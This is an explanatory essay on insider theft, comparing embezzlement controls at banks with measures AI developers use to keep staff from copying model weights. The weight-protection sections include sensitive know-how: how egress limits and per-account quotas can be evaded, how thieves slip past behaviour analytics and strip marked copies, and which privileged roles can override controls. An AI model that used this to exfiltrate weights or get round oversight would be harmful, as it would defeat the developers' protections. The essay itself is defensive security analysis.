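The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If only 5% of honest staff showed the sign, the company would flag about 51 people, and each would have about a one in 60 chance of being the thief. If half of honest staff showed it, the chance would be about one in 600. With ten thieves among the 1,000 employees and the original 20%, it would be about one in 25. With one thief, a flagged person would be at least as likely to be guilty as innocent only if the sign appeared in no more than about one in 1,200 honest employees. Money trouble and irritability are far more common than that, so no list that includes them would meet this standard.

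A company that spent two working days on each flagged person would need about 400 working days, and it would still have to recognise the thief when it investigated him. Honest staff would also come under suspicion. A third of the Entitled Independents had shown dissatisfaction, and treating a fifth of the workforce as suspects could create more dissatisfaction, although none of these studies measured that effect. Hanley and colleagues advise legal, personnel and privacy staff to review any monitoring before it starts, and they caution that monitoring techniques are no guarantee.

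An employee's departure is a more useful signal than his character. If 100 of the 1,000 leave each year, the company could review what each of them copied in the last month, when 56% of the CERT thieves stole. Most leavers would be innocent here too, but the reviewer could check for theft directly in the record of copied files instead of inferring it from a record of someone's moods. If the review finds something, the company has to check earlier months as well, which Google failed to do when it first questioned Ding.

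### Suspicion based on nationality

In 22 of the 29 cases that Collins and colleagues studied, the insider stole for an organisation in the country where he was born. The same was true in 16 of the 18 cases in which the foreign organisation took part in the theft or knew of it. Foreign organisations evidently look for help among people with ties to their country, and a company has good reason to warn its staff about such approaches.

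These numbers describe people who stole for foreign organisations, but an employer needs to know what proportion of its foreign-born employees steal. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 employees were born in one particular country and the company somehow knew the thief was among them. Even then, 99 of the 100 would be innocent. In practice the company would not know this, so the expected proportion of innocent people in the group would be higher.

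Watching people because of where they were born would also miss most thieves. Only a quarter of Moore and colleagues' 48 cases involved a foreign beneficiary. If about three-quarters of those thieves were helping their country of birth, as in the 29 cases, roughly one theft in five fits that pattern. The two sets of cases are small and may overlap. The share at an AI company could also be higher, because foreign demand for AI secrets may be greater than it was for the products of 2011.

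It could also be lower, because both sets consist of cases that became public, many of them through prosecutions. If investigators look harder at employees from certain countries, they will find more thieves among them, even if people from elsewhere steal just as often. An employer who relied on those figures would repeat the bias and, in the United States, could face a claim of national-origin discrimination.

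Rules about conduct avoid most of these problems. A company can ask all its staff to report outside jobs, paid consulting offers and requests for confidential information, and check the answers when it has reason to. Ding's undisclosed post at Rongshu would have broken such a rule whatever his nationality.

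## Detection of missing money and of copied files

An employee who takes $2,000 from a till and does nothing to hide it will be caught when someone counts the till. Most embezzlers therefore try to hide the shortage. In the 2026 ACFE survey, only 11% of cases involved no concealment. The most common method was creating false paper documents (39%), followed by altering genuine ones (33%). In 7% of cases, the thief had forced or altered an account reconciliation.

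An embezzler who falsifies records to hide a shortage gives the employer something to find, because a false record may conflict with a true one elsewhere. An engineer who copies a file leaves no shortage. He may want to hide the copying, as Aleynikov did when he erased his commands at Goldman Sachs, but he has to do that only once.

### A lapping scheme week by week

Lapping hides stolen payments by crediting each customer with money that came from the next one. Suppose a clerk at a small supplier both collects customers' cash and records it in the accounts, two jobs that separation of duties would give to different people. Customer A pays a bill of $1,000 and the clerk keeps the money, so the books still show the bill as unpaid. If the clerk does nothing, the company will send A a reminder and A will produce a receipt.

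In the second week customer B pays $1,500. The clerk records $1,000 of it as A's payment, which clears A's account, and keeps the other $500. Now B seems to owe $1,500, so she needs customer C's money to cover B.

| Week | Cash received | Recorded as an earlier customer's payment | Kept by the clerk | Account left short | Total stolen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,000 from A | None | $1,000 | A, by $1,000 | $1,000 |
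| 2 | $1,500 from B | $1,000 for A | $500 | B, by $1,500 | $1,500 |
| 3 | $2,000 from C | $1,500 for B | $500 | C, by $2,000 | $2,000 |
| 4 | $2,500 from D | $2,000 for C | $500 | D, by $2,500 | $2,500 |

One customer's account is always short by everything the clerk has stolen so far. Even if she took nothing in week 4, she would still have to move C's $2,000 shortage to D, and then to the next customer, until she paid it back. She also needs new payments large enough to cover the shortage. Lapping depends on a continuous inflow of payments, according to AccountingTools' *Lapping fraud definition*, and becomes harder to keep up if payments slow down.

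*Lapping It Up* (Journal of Accountancy, 2002), by ACFE founder Joseph Wells, describes a programmer named Nelson who used a computer to hide a theft. Nelson owed his employer, a financial institution in New Orleans, $15,000 and would lose his job if he did not repay it. He could change live customer accounts, so he moved the money from a customer with a large balance to an account he had opened in his uncle's name. An ordinary transfer would have appeared on the customer's statement, so he altered the field that held the closing balance.

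The bank printed statements for different customers on different days of the month, which gave Nelson about 29 days before any one customer could notice. He wrote a program that moved the shortage from account to account on that schedule. Then he stole more, until the total reached $150,000 and involved thousands of accounts. The scheme failed after about nine months because he forgot that February had only 28 days. Customers came in with statements whose opening balances did not match the previous month's closing balances. Nelson confessed and went to prison for 15 months.

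### How other people's records and absences expose the thief

An accountant who compared the clerk's accounts with the bank deposits for week 2 would find no difference, because she recorded $1,000 of payments and deposited $1,000. Reconciliation catches her only if someone else controls one of the records. If a colleague listed each payment as it arrived, the list for week 2 would show $1,500 from B, while her accounts showed $1,000 from A. Bazeley's bank lacked this protection because he reconciled the tellers' books himself.

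An auditor can check the accounts against the customers' own records. If he phones D at the end of week 4, he learns that D has paid $2,500 that the accounts show as unpaid. The visit has to be a surprise, because a clerk who knew the date could borrow $2,500, credit D's account, and steal the money again once the auditor had left. Lapping makes customers who pay on time look late, and the accounting firm Porte Brown's *Accounts Receivable Fraud* also recommends reviewing the ageing analysis, a list of unpaid bills by how late they are.

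Suppose the clerk goes on vacation in week 5 and customer E pays $3,000. Her replacement correctly credits the payment to E, so D's account stays short until the company sends a reminder and D objects.

American bank supervisors have long relied on this effect. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Required Absences from Sensitive Positions* (1996), issued after large trading losses caused by illegal activity, tells banks to keep staff in sensitive posts away from their duties for at least two consecutive weeks, since most embezzlement requires the offender's constant presence. The absence must last long enough for all pending transactions to clear, and another employee must do the daily work. The bank must also cut off the absent person's remote access and stop colleagues from carrying out her instructions. Otherwise the clerk could phone the office and ask someone to put E's $3,000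 towards D's account.

An unplanned absence can also expose a theft. OBA (2021), a bankers' association, describes a New York bank employee whom prosecutors had charged that April with stealing more than $1.7 million. They alleged that the theft was discovered when illness forced her to take leave. The charges were still pending when OBA wrote. In a case from Withum's *Lapping of Cash Receipts*, a bookkeeper agreed that something in the accounts looked unusual and offered to investigate the next morning. She called in sick instead and never came back, and outside accountants worked out her lapping scheme within a few hours.

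Two weeks' leave would probably not have exposed Nelson, because his program moved the shortage without him. A replacement would have had to read the code to find it. Mandatory vacation is much better at exposing concealment that the thief does by hand.

### Survey evidence on vacations, audits and monitoring

In the ACFE survey, job rotation and mandatory vacation count as one control, which 27% of the victims had. Surprise audits were more common, at 44%. The last column below is each median loss divided by the corresponding median duration, a rough measure of how quickly the money was lost.

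| Control | Median loss with and without it | Median duration with and without it | Rough loss per month with and without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | $65,000 and $128,000 | 8 and 12 months | $8,100 and $10,700 |
| Surprise audits | $74,000 and $149,000 | 8 and 16 months | $9,300 and $9,300 |
| Proactive data monitoring | $70,000 and $150,000 | 9 and 16 months | $7,800 and $9,400 |
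| Hotline | $100,000 and $150,000 | 12 and 17 months | $8,300 and $8,800 |

Victims with surprise audits lost money at about the same monthly rate as victims without them, but for half as long, as expected if audits ended schemes sooner but did not change how fast people stole. Employers with job rotation or mandatory vacation also lost money about a quarter more slowly, which earlier detection does not explain. Either the policy discourages thieves from taking as much, or these employers differ in some other way.

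Among organisations with at least 100 employees, 32% required vacations, against 8% of smaller ones, so size may affect the comparison. Banks may affect it too. Bank regulators expect banks to require time away from work, and the median fraud in banking and financial services lasted 8 months, the same as at employers that required vacations. Some of the apparent benefit of required vacations could therefore come from banks' other measures to detect theft.

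The pattern also appeared in ACFE's 2016 study, which linked the policy to losses 47.6% lower and frauds 44.4% shorter, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *reasons to take a vacation*. But the same confounding could have produced the result in both years. The 2026 survey also found that perpetrators who had refused to take vacations went undetected for a median of 18 months and caused a median loss of $250,000, which fits the idea that an embezzler cannot safely take time off.

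Account reconciliation uncovered only 5% of the cases, after a median of 8 months, compared with 24 months for cases that employers learned about from the police. The 5% probably understates the value of reconciliation. ACFE asked examiners to describe their largest case of the past two years, and a shortage that a bank finds the same evening rarely grows large enough to qualify. Reconciliation also deters many people from stealing because they know that someone will count the money.

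### The restaurant study

The evidence of cause and effect is better for monitoring software. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) covers 392 restaurants from five chains, in 38 American states, that installed a program to detect theft by waiters. One common trick worked much like lapping. After a customer paid cash for a drink, the waiter used the computer to move the drink to the bill of a new customer who had ordered the same thing. He then reprinted the first bill without the drink and kept the difference. The program sent managers a weekly report that named the waiters in obvious cases.

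The restaurants got the software at different times, depending on when the vendor's installation team could reach them and apparently not on how much theft they had. Pierce and colleagues could therefore compare restaurants that already had it with others that were still waiting, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose theft fell from $110 to $80 a week at a restaurant that had just installed the program, and from $110 to $104 at restaurants without it. The general decline would account for $6 of the $30 fall, and the program would get credit for the other $24. The researchers used a regression to make this comparison across all the restaurants and weeks:

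*theft = the restaurant's usual level + an effect common to all restaurants that week + β if the program is installed + random variation*

The vendor also ran its detection program on records from before the installation, so the researchers had the same measure of theft for both periods. After installation, the theft that the program could identify fell by an estimated $24 or so a week, or 22%. The effect grew from $7 in the first month to $48 in the third, although the data ended before some restaurants reached their third month. When the researchers replaced the real installation dates with random ones, the effects mostly disappeared.

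Revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%, far more than the measured fall in theft. The program flagged only cases too blatant for a waiter to deny, so it may have stopped a lot of theft that it did not count. Waiters may also have sold more to make up for lost income, since they live largely on tips. The journal version of *Cleaning House* considers other explanations, including a sense of fairness and a feeling that management was watching everything more closely.

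Most of the improvement came from people who already worked there. Managers rarely fired the waiters whom the software identified. Some managers told staff about the software in advance, hoping to prevent theft. Waiters with a record of theft left at a higher rate than others, but seldom within two weeks of a report about them, so most of those who left probably did so by choice.

The study measures theft with the same program that was meant to deter it, so waiters could have switched to tricks that the program did not recognise. The rise in revenue suggests that they did not do this on a large scale. Pierce and colleagues also cite a true experiment in call centres, where a higher risk of audit led some workers to make fewer false reports of donations.

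Both studies are about small dishonest acts repeated many times. A waiter who learns about the monitoring software can stop stealing next week and give up only a few dollars an hour. An engineer who has accepted a much better job may need to steal only once, for a larger reward. Monitoring could still deter him if he knew about it before he copied anything, but there appears to be no comparable study of copied files.

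### Mandatory vacation for staff who can copy files

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include mandatory vacations and duty rotation for staff with high privileges among the level 4 measures for protecting algorithmic insights. Like banks, they reason that misuse is more likely to be discovered when someone else does the work for a while.

Mandatory leave can expose the theft of files only while the theft is still going on. An engineer who has finished copying model weights has no continuing fraud to hide, and a colleague who takes over his job for two weeks will find the original file intact. Linwei Ding spent five months in China after his first uploads from Google, and his absence did not expose the theft.

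A continuing theft may leave traces in an employee's routine work. An administrator might have set up a nightly job that sends new documents to an outside server, or he might have to renew an exception in the network's filters each week or reapprove an extra account's access to the weights each month. A replacement who takes over these tasks could find a job with no owner or a request for approval that nobody can explain. He might find nothing if the job runs by itself, as Nelson's program did. The company is more likely to detect the theft if it asks the replacement to justify every scheduled job, account and exception he inherits, as well as keep the systems running.

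Mandatory two-week leave would reveal almost nothing about what most researchers had copied, because nobody has to take over their reading while they are away. The company would lose two weeks of their work, unless the leave replaced an ordinary vacation. The policy makes more sense for the few administrators who control storage, permissions and logs, although no published data show that it has caught any of them stealing files.

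An absence also makes suspicious activity easier to spot in the logs. If the employee's access really is switched off, any activity under his name during those two weeks is suspicious in itself. He may have a hidden way in, or somebody else may be using his account.

### How much early detection saves

According to the ACFE, a typical fraud costs $9,400 a month. Employers with a vacation policy find frauds four months sooner than those without one, which at that rate would save about $37,600. The two groups' median losses differ by $63,000, so about $25,000 must come from something other than the shorter time. The monthly rate is also an average, and median losses rose from $40,000 for frauds found within six months to $1,115,000 for those that lasted more than five years.

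This arithmetic does not apply to weights, because a thief with one complete copy can run the model as well as he could with ten. The table compares the typical money fraud with two invented cases, one in which an employee copies a weights file on the first day and another in which an employee copies 100 confidential documents a month.

| Time until discovery | Money taken | Documents taken | Weights taken |
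|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | $9,400 | 100 | The whole file |
| 4 months | $37,600 | 400 | The whole file |
| 8 months | $75,200 | 800 | The whole file |
| 12 months | $112,800 | 1,200 | The whole file |

Moving the discovery from month 12 to month 8 prevents the theft of $37,600 and 400 documents, but not the theft of the file. To prevent that, someone would have to notice the copying while it was under way. A terabyte takes a little over two hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second, so an analyst who reads the alert the next morning is too late to stop it.

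A company that discovers the theft of a file may still be able to limit the damage, because the thief may not yet have sold or used it. Discovery also protects later models, since a thief who keeps his job could copy each new version.

Early detection helps most when an employee takes documents over many months. If Google had questioned Ding seriously after his first day of uploads, he would have had 129 files instead of more than 1,000. Collins and colleagues described a research engineer who sold his employer's secrets for more than five years. Each year he went undetected gave the buyer another year of research.

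The loss may not grow evenly as files are copied. The first 100 documents might include the one that matters, if the thief knows what he is looking for. But design documents can be worth little until the set is nearly complete, in which case early discovery prevents almost all of the loss. Thieves who copy only in their last weeks at the company, as many in the CERT cases did, leave it much less time to detect the copying.

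### Access logs as a cash count

Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company can't detect the theft by looking for a missing file, but it can count how often the file was opened. Suppose that programs load a model's weights 400 times in a month, for testing, research and the public service. The system that schedules these programs keeps its own list, which shows 399 approved jobs that needed the file. Somebody has to explain the extra load, just as they would have to explain a cash shortage in a till.

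This is a true reconciliation because it compares two records of the same events. As with the clerk's books, it works only if the person who can read the weights cannot edit either record. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend write-once storage for security logs at level 4, so that nobody can overwrite or delete an entry. At level 3 they recommend that the company give administrators access only for a limited time and a stated reason, such as a numbered request, and keep a record of how they use it. Those requests can supply the second record.

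The method suits weights, because few people need to read the file directly and programs do most of the loading. It would not work for documents, because a researcher may open hundreds of them in a month and nobody could approve each one in advance. A company can instead count transfers to personal accounts and removable drives, since the expected number is close to zero, though this would miss a researcher who photographed his screen.

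Someone also has to review the logs, as Google's unread record of Ding's uploads shows. A company could schedule these reviews as banks schedule cash counts, choosing several employees at random each week and checking a full year of their transfers. A thief could not evade this kind of surprise audit by behaving well that week. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose random spot checks at level 3, though theirs cover workspaces, devices and the handling of sensitive material.

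### Reviews of unusual access

Behaviour analytics, another measure at level 3, automates part of this review. Software learns what each person normally opens, and when, and raises an alert if the pattern changes. It might flag an engineer who has opened 20 documents a week for two years and then opens 600 on a Sunday. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also want alerts when somebody repeatedly copies material from several compartments to the same place, which is a more specific sign of theft than a jump in the number of documents opened.

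A patient thief can avoid standing out by taking, for example, five extra documents a week from his first month in the job, because the software will treat this as normal for him. Changes of project, deadlines and new staff also produce unusual behaviour, and most alerts will concern honest people for the same reason that most warning signs do.

The fraud survey suggests modest expectations for automated monitoring. Although 49% of the victims had proactive data monitoring, automated monitoring first uncovered only 3% of the cases, after a median of 7 months. Financial transactions are also easier to check than reading habits, because a payment can be compared with an invoice.

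### Marked copies

A company can give each employee a slightly different copy of a document, so that it can trace a leaked copy to the employee who received it. Suppose a training guide has ten sentences that the company can each word in two ways without changing the meaning. That gives 2^10, or 1,024, versions, enough for a company of 1,000 people. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend such markers at level 4. They also recommend canary traps. These are false variants of a secret, such as a training recipe with altered settings, and the company watches for them to appear outside.

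A thief can remove markers in the file itself by pasting the text into a new file, and he can remove markers in the wording too by explaining the idea in his own words. Two employees can also compare their copies, find the differences and mix the versions, and the mixture might point to an innocent colleague. Even an unmixed copy identifies only the person who received it, who may only have lost a laptop. Canary traps can also mislead a researcher, who may waste an expensive training run on an altered recipe.

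The company also has to see the leaked copy, and it would have nothing to compare if a competitor used a stolen recipe inside its own laboratory. Marked copies are therefore better for identifying the source of a public leak than for discovering a secret sale.

### Tips from colleagues, customers and suppliers

Tips uncovered 43% of the frauds in the 2026 survey, nearly three times as many as internal audit, the next most common method. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, customers 21% and suppliers 11%. Customers and suppliers often notice embezzlement because it affects them. For example, D complains when the company asks again for money he has already paid. Nobody outside the company loses anything when an engineer copies a file, so AI companies should not expect many tips from outsiders until somebody uses or advertises the stolen material. The tip that exposed Ding came after he had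 appeared in public.

Colleagues may notice more. They might hear about a start-up that an employee has not declared, wonder why he wants documents from another team's project, or be asked to scan his badge for him. Most will see only one such detail, which could have an innocent explanation, so they need a way to report it without accusing anyone of a crime.

Victims with a formal reporting channel found the fraud after a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months for those without one. Of the employees who gave a useful tip, 71% had been trained to recognise fraud. Larger organisations are more likely to have both a reporting channel and training, so the figures overstate what a channel adds. Many people avoid the official channel. Among whistleblowers who went to a person instead, 32% told their direct supervisor, so ordinary managers also need to know how to handle a report.

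### Secrecy rules and people who report safety concerns

Rules that protect secrets can discourage employees from reporting a thief. At level 3, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend separate confidentiality agreements for each compartment. At level 4, they add reviews of employees' publications and social media, and a programme that monitors the content of staff communications. An employee who knows that the security team may read his messages could decide it is safer not to report a colleague copying files, or a dangerous result that the company has not disclosed.

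AI companies have already had disputes over what employees may say about them. In May 2024 journalists reported that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI later dropped the terms. The next month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter asking for anonymous ways to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and independent experts. They said that broad confidentiality agreements kept them from speaking to anyone except the companies that might be at fault.

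American law gives such people some protection. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer if the sole purpose is to report a suspected violation of the law. This does not cover an employee who thinks a model is dangerous but knows of no law the company has broken. California's 2025 act on frontier AI protects reports of catastrophic risk and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel for them. But its protection against retaliation covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer in another department might not qualify.

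Monitoring software cannot easily distinguish a whistleblower from a thief, because someone gathering evidence of a hidden safety problem may also open documents outside his usual work and copy them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend, at level 2, a way for staff to report security concerns and insider abuses without fear of reprisal. A company could extend this to safety concerns and hide the reports from the security team. The people who receive the reports would need clearance to look up the documents themselves, so that the employee could describe what he had seen without copying it.

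## Limits on what one person can do alone with model weights

An engineer with unrestricted access could copy a one-terabyte model in a couple of hours, before anyone had read an alert. A company therefore needs controls that stop one person from finishing the copy. Banks have long used such controls for cash, and several suit weights better than the cash count does.

### How a bank limits its own staff

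Banks divide the work of lending so that one person approves a loan, another releases the money and a third records it. Someone who did all three jobs could lend to a borrower he had invented and falsify the books to match, but with separation of duties he would need an accomplice.

Barings, a London bank, lacked that separation in its Singapore office. Nick Leeson ran both the trading desk and the office that recorded and settled its trades. Internal auditors recommended in 1994 that he give up the second job, but he kept it and used it to hide losses that reached about £827 million and ruined the bank in 1995. Leeson was hiding bad trades, not stealing cash, but he had the same opportunity as a clerk who both collects payments and keeps the accounts.

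The vault is under dual control. Two employees each know half of the combination, or each can open one of two locks, so neither can get in alone and each sees what the other takes out. Some vaults also have a time lock that keeps the door shut overnight, even for people who know the combination.

A teller has to work alone for much of the day, so the bank limits the amounts she handles. It might have her send anything over $10,000 in her drawer to the vault and get a supervisor's approval for any withdrawal over $5,000. She can still steal, but she can't take more in a day than the drawer holds.

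### Clark and Wilson's rules

In 1987 David Clark, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Wilson, of the accounting firm Ernst & Whinney, turned commercial rules like these into a model for computers. American military security standards mostly governed who could read a secret. Clark and Wilson argued that businesses worried more about integrity, meaning that no user, even an authorised one, should be able to change records in a way that loses or falsifies assets. Their paper prompted a workshop that October, described in NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

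They took two ideas from accounting. One was the well-formed transaction, a change that keeps the records consistent, as when a bookkeeper who takes $500 out of the cash account must enter the same $500 somewhere else. The other was separation of duties. Their example was a purchase, in which different people order the goods, record their arrival, record the invoice and authorise the payment. The nine rules of the model amount to this:

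- Staff may change protected data only by running approved programs.
- Somebody must certify that each program leaves valid data valid.
- The system keeps a list of which person may run which program on which data, and the list must keep duties separate.
- The system checks who the user is before it runs the program.
- Every program writes a record of what it did to a log that users can add to but not alter.
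- A program that accepts outside input must turn it into valid data or reject it.
- A separate procedure checks that the data are valid, as a stock count checks the books.
- Only the person who certifies a program may change the list of who can use it, and that person may not run the program.

Nelson, the programmer in New Orleans who moved a $15,000 shortage from one customer's account to the next, wrote his own program and ran it on live accounts. Clark and Wilson's rules would have prevented this by requiring someone else to certify the program, and that person would have had to explain why it altered closing balances.

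Businesses did not always follow Clark and Wilson's model exactly. Nash and Poland examined a widely used commercial product for protecting financial transactions. Its policy was sensible and included separation of duties, but it failed the model's rules. They also described dynamic separation of duties, which lets people change roles between transactions. A clerk might enter one payment and approve another, but never do both for the same payment. This suits a small team of engineers, who could approve one another's requests so the company wouldn't have to hire full-time approvers.

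The Clark-Wilson model needs one change before it can protect weights. It was designed to prevent wrongful changes to data, and copying a file changes nothing, so the weights would still pass every validity check after a theft. A company has to treat reading the weights as a controlled operation too, and the person who certifies a program has to check whether its output could contain them. A program that sends a question to the AI model and returns a paragraph of text passes, and one that returns the weight file does not. The company can then let hundreds of researchers run the first program and almost nobody run the second.

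### Controls on storage and access

| Control at a bank | Equivalent for weights | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Most cash stays in the vault | Weights stay on a few servers and never on laptops | People who run the servers |
| Two people open the vault | A second person approves access to weights, or code that touches them | Collusion or careless approval |
| Limit on a teller's drawer and payouts | Egress limit | Smaller files and permitted bulk transfers |
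| Cashier and bookkeeper are different people | People who can read weights cannot change permissions or logs | An administrator who can do both |

Model weights are files, so a company can keep them in a few places, which it cannot do with its researchers' knowledge. Fewer copies mean fewer machines to guard and fewer logs to read. RAND includes the copy-resistant interfaces it recommended in its requirements for SL3, the security level meant to stop insiders. But a model that serves the public has to stay online, which limits how far a company can isolate it.

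Level 4 adds controls that are harder to switch off. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, notes that RAND's SL4 requires hardware to enforce the egress limit. An administrator with the right password can raise a limit set in network software, but he cannot speed up a slow physical link with a command. SL4 also includes binary allowlisting, which lets a computer run only approved programs.

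To defend against the most capable states, RAND recommended completely isolated networks for training and research. It also recommended that developers work on special hardware that would hold the weights and process queries without ever releasing the weights. Banks already keep their cryptographic keys in such devices, called hardware security modules.

A second person can approve either an engineer's access to the model weights or the specific program the engineer wants to run. Suppose an engineer asks for two hours' access to find out why a model is running slowly. A colleague finds the reason plausible and approves, but does not see what the engineer does in those two hours, whereas the second employee at the vault stands beside the first. If the engineer must instead submit the program he wants to run, the colleague can read it and see whether it copies the weights. Reviewing the program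 takes longer but gives protection much closer to that of dual control. It also requires an approver who understands the code, since a malicious program can look like a routine one.

### The arithmetic of an egress limit

An egress limit takes advantage of the size of the file. The time needed to copy a model out is

*time = number of parameters × bytes per parameter ÷ bytes per second allowed out*

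A model with one trillion parameters (the numbers learned in training), stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. Copying it takes about 28 hours at 10 megabytes a second and about 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second.

| Model | File size | Time at 10 megabytes a second | Time at 100 kilobytes a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion parameters, one byte each | 1 terabyte | 28 hours | 116 days |
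| 1 trillion parameters, half a byte each | 500 gigabytes | 14 hours | 58 days |
| 100 billion parameters, one byte each | 100 gigabytes | 2.8 hours | 12 days |
| 100 billion parameters, half a byte each | 50 gigabytes | 1.4 hours | 6 days |

The limit therefore protects a company's largest models best. Compression weakens this protection because storing each parameter in fewer bytes makes the file smaller, though it usually reduces the model's quality somewhat. A small model trained to imitate a large one may also be worth stealing, and it takes much less time to transfer.

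The limit has to cover everything that leaves the machines holding the weights. If the company instead allows each account 100 kilobytes a second, someone who controls 20 accounts can move 2 megabytes a second and finish copying the terabyte in about six days. A company-wide limit would not work either, because a public service that sends out a million tokens a second, at about four bytes each, already uses 4 megabytes a second. The company therefore has to separate the path that carries answers to customers from the storage that holds the file. A network limit also doesn't stop someone who can reach the servers and remove a drive.

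The limit also has to allow permitted bulk transfers. Developers run their models in many data centres, some belonging to other companies, and each needs a full copy. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) lists models available through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, and a version for the American government on Amazon's networks for secret and top-secret work. No developer would wait 116 days to open a new data centre, so somebody must have the authority to lift the limit for a transfer. An insider with that authority, or with influence over where the transfer goes, doesn't need to defeat the limit.

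A daily limit can protect model weights better than it protects cash. A teller who can take $500 a day unnoticed has $5,000 to spend after ten days. A thief who has copied 10% of a weights file probably can't use any of it, because a model needs nearly all its layers to work. If an egress limit stretches the copying over 116 days and the company catches him on day 100, it may have prevented almost the entire loss.

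Limiting how fast data can leave a company's network slows a thief, but someone still has to catch him. Google took 19 months to discover Linwei Ding's first uploads. To make copying a terabyte take that long, a company would have to limit the flow to about 20 kilobytes a second, less than an employee uses to read email. It is more practical to set a looser limit and look for unusual traffic every day. With a limit of 100 kilobytes a second, daily reviewers would have more than 100 chances to notice the copying, compared with one at 10 megabytes a second.

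### What the developers say they do

Anthropic has published more about its controls than its main competitors have. In May 2025 it introduced AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections with the release of Claude Opus 4. ASL-3 is a level on Anthropic's own scale and differs from RAND's SL3. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), employees who need access to weights must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's authorisation at the time. The permission expires automatically.

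Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the environments that hold weights. It called this control preliminary and more experimental than the others, which it had largely copied from other security-conscious organisations. It expected to reach limits low enough that a thief would find it very difficult to finish stealing the weights before someone noticed, even if he had broken into much of the system. A side benefit of introducing the limits was that the company had to find out what data was leaving its systems and why. According to the same document, 5.2% of its employees worked in security, and the company was still reducing "exceptions and bypasses" to its controls.

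Anthropic's standard for these measures covers only "basic" insiders, whom a footnote defines as people without permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights. Anyone who has such access, or can request it for a limited time, counts as a "sophisticated" insider and falls outside the standard. The labels depend on access rather than skill, so even a new engineer who can request an hour's access counts as sophisticated. The standard therefore excludes nearly everyone who could commit something like embezzlement with the weights.

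Anthropic widened this exclusion on 14 May 2025, the same month it introduced the protections. The earlier version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Staff with access are still watched, and two-person approval applies to them above all, but Anthropic does not claim that its controls are good enough against them. According to the footnote, it is working on stronger ones.

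The exclusion was still in place in August 2026. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (rud.is, 2026), a security blog's account of the company's 186-page report, lists ten controls on weights, including egress limits, two-party approval, lists of approved programs, and hourly re-authentication for privileged cloud accounts. Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten without indicating which six, so outsiders cannot tell whether the egress limit or the approval rule has a known gap. Keeping a gap secret is reasonable, since a thief could use it, but the public then has to rely on the company's word. According to rud.is, Anthropic also said that no frontier developer, itself included, could currently stop sophisticated insiders and states with new methods of attack.

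In a roadmap updated in May 2026, Anthropic moved the first phase of its more ambitious security research from May to September so that staff could work on broader improvements, which it aims to finish by July 2027. It also doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By January 2027, it wants to have central records of all its critical development work and to use AI to search them for worrying behaviour by insiders, both people and AI systems.

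OpenAI said in June 2024 that access to its storage for research weights needed approval from more than one person, and that its research environment could send traffic only to a list of approved destinations. Such a list would have stopped Sergey Aleynikov, who found a German server that Goldman Sachs had forgotten to block. The list controls where data goes but not how much, so it complements an egress limit.

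OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, requires extra security for models that reach its "Critical" threshold, even during development. *Closing the AI Security Gap* quotes this rule with approval but finds the actual measures vague or missing. The commentary also notes that some internal models may never be tested for whether they have reached the threshold. This matters for theft by staff because unreleased models often have the fewest safeguards, and a thief may prefer them.

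Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, published in May 2024, came closest to using the language of dual control. One of its security levels would have prevented anyone outside the core research team from accessing raw weights alone, with exceptions for business need. Later versions refer to RAND's security levels instead. The September 2025 version recommends roughly SL3 for a model that substantially speeds up AI research and SL4 for one that could automate it. These recommendations apply to models with particular abilities and do not describe how Google protects its weights today.

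According to the commentary, the leading developers are broadly at SL3, and Anthropic has also adopted SL4's approved program lists and part of its egress limit. If SL3 is meant to stop insiders, this rating is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's statement that its standard does not cover insiders with access to the weights. Developers may have most of the measures on RAND's list without the protection those measures are meant to provide.

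### Who can override the controls

In the ACFE survey, the main cause was a lack of internal controls in 33% of the frauds, someone overriding existing controls in 19%, and a lack of management review in 18%. The override cases show that having a rule is not enough to prevent fraud. The survey includes only frauds that succeeded for a while, so it can't show how many attempts the controls stopped.

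Override of controls was the main weakness in about a fifth of fraud cases at every rank, from ordinary staff to owners. But the median fraud by an ordinary employee cost $50,000 and lasted 8 months, while the median fraud by an owner or executive cost $475,000 and lasted 23 months. Senior people control larger sums, and subordinates are less likely to question them. In frauds by owners and executives, examiners often blamed a poor example from the top, which few approval rules could fix.

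Several kinds of people might be able to bypass an AI company's controls. An administrator of the approval system could grant himself access or add a second account. Network engineers can raise the egress limit. Security staff often have emergency access, and a cloud provider's employees control the underlying machines. A chief executive may have no technical access, but he can tell someone who does that a transfer is urgent.

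Under Clark and Wilson's last rule, an administrator who decides who may use a program must not be able to use it, so the person who edits the access list should have no way to read the weights. The network engineer who can raise the limit should need a second engineer's approval, and the change should alert someone outside their team. Executives are harder to restrain because the people who enforce the rules work for them.

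Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that companies whose AI can replace their researchers or greatly accelerate their work adopt controls that bind everyone, "up to and including the company's CEO" and the most privileged engineers. The recommendation addresses internal misuse of powerful models, which includes more than theft. Anthropic presents it as a goal for the whole industry and says it cannot commit to following such recommendations on its own.

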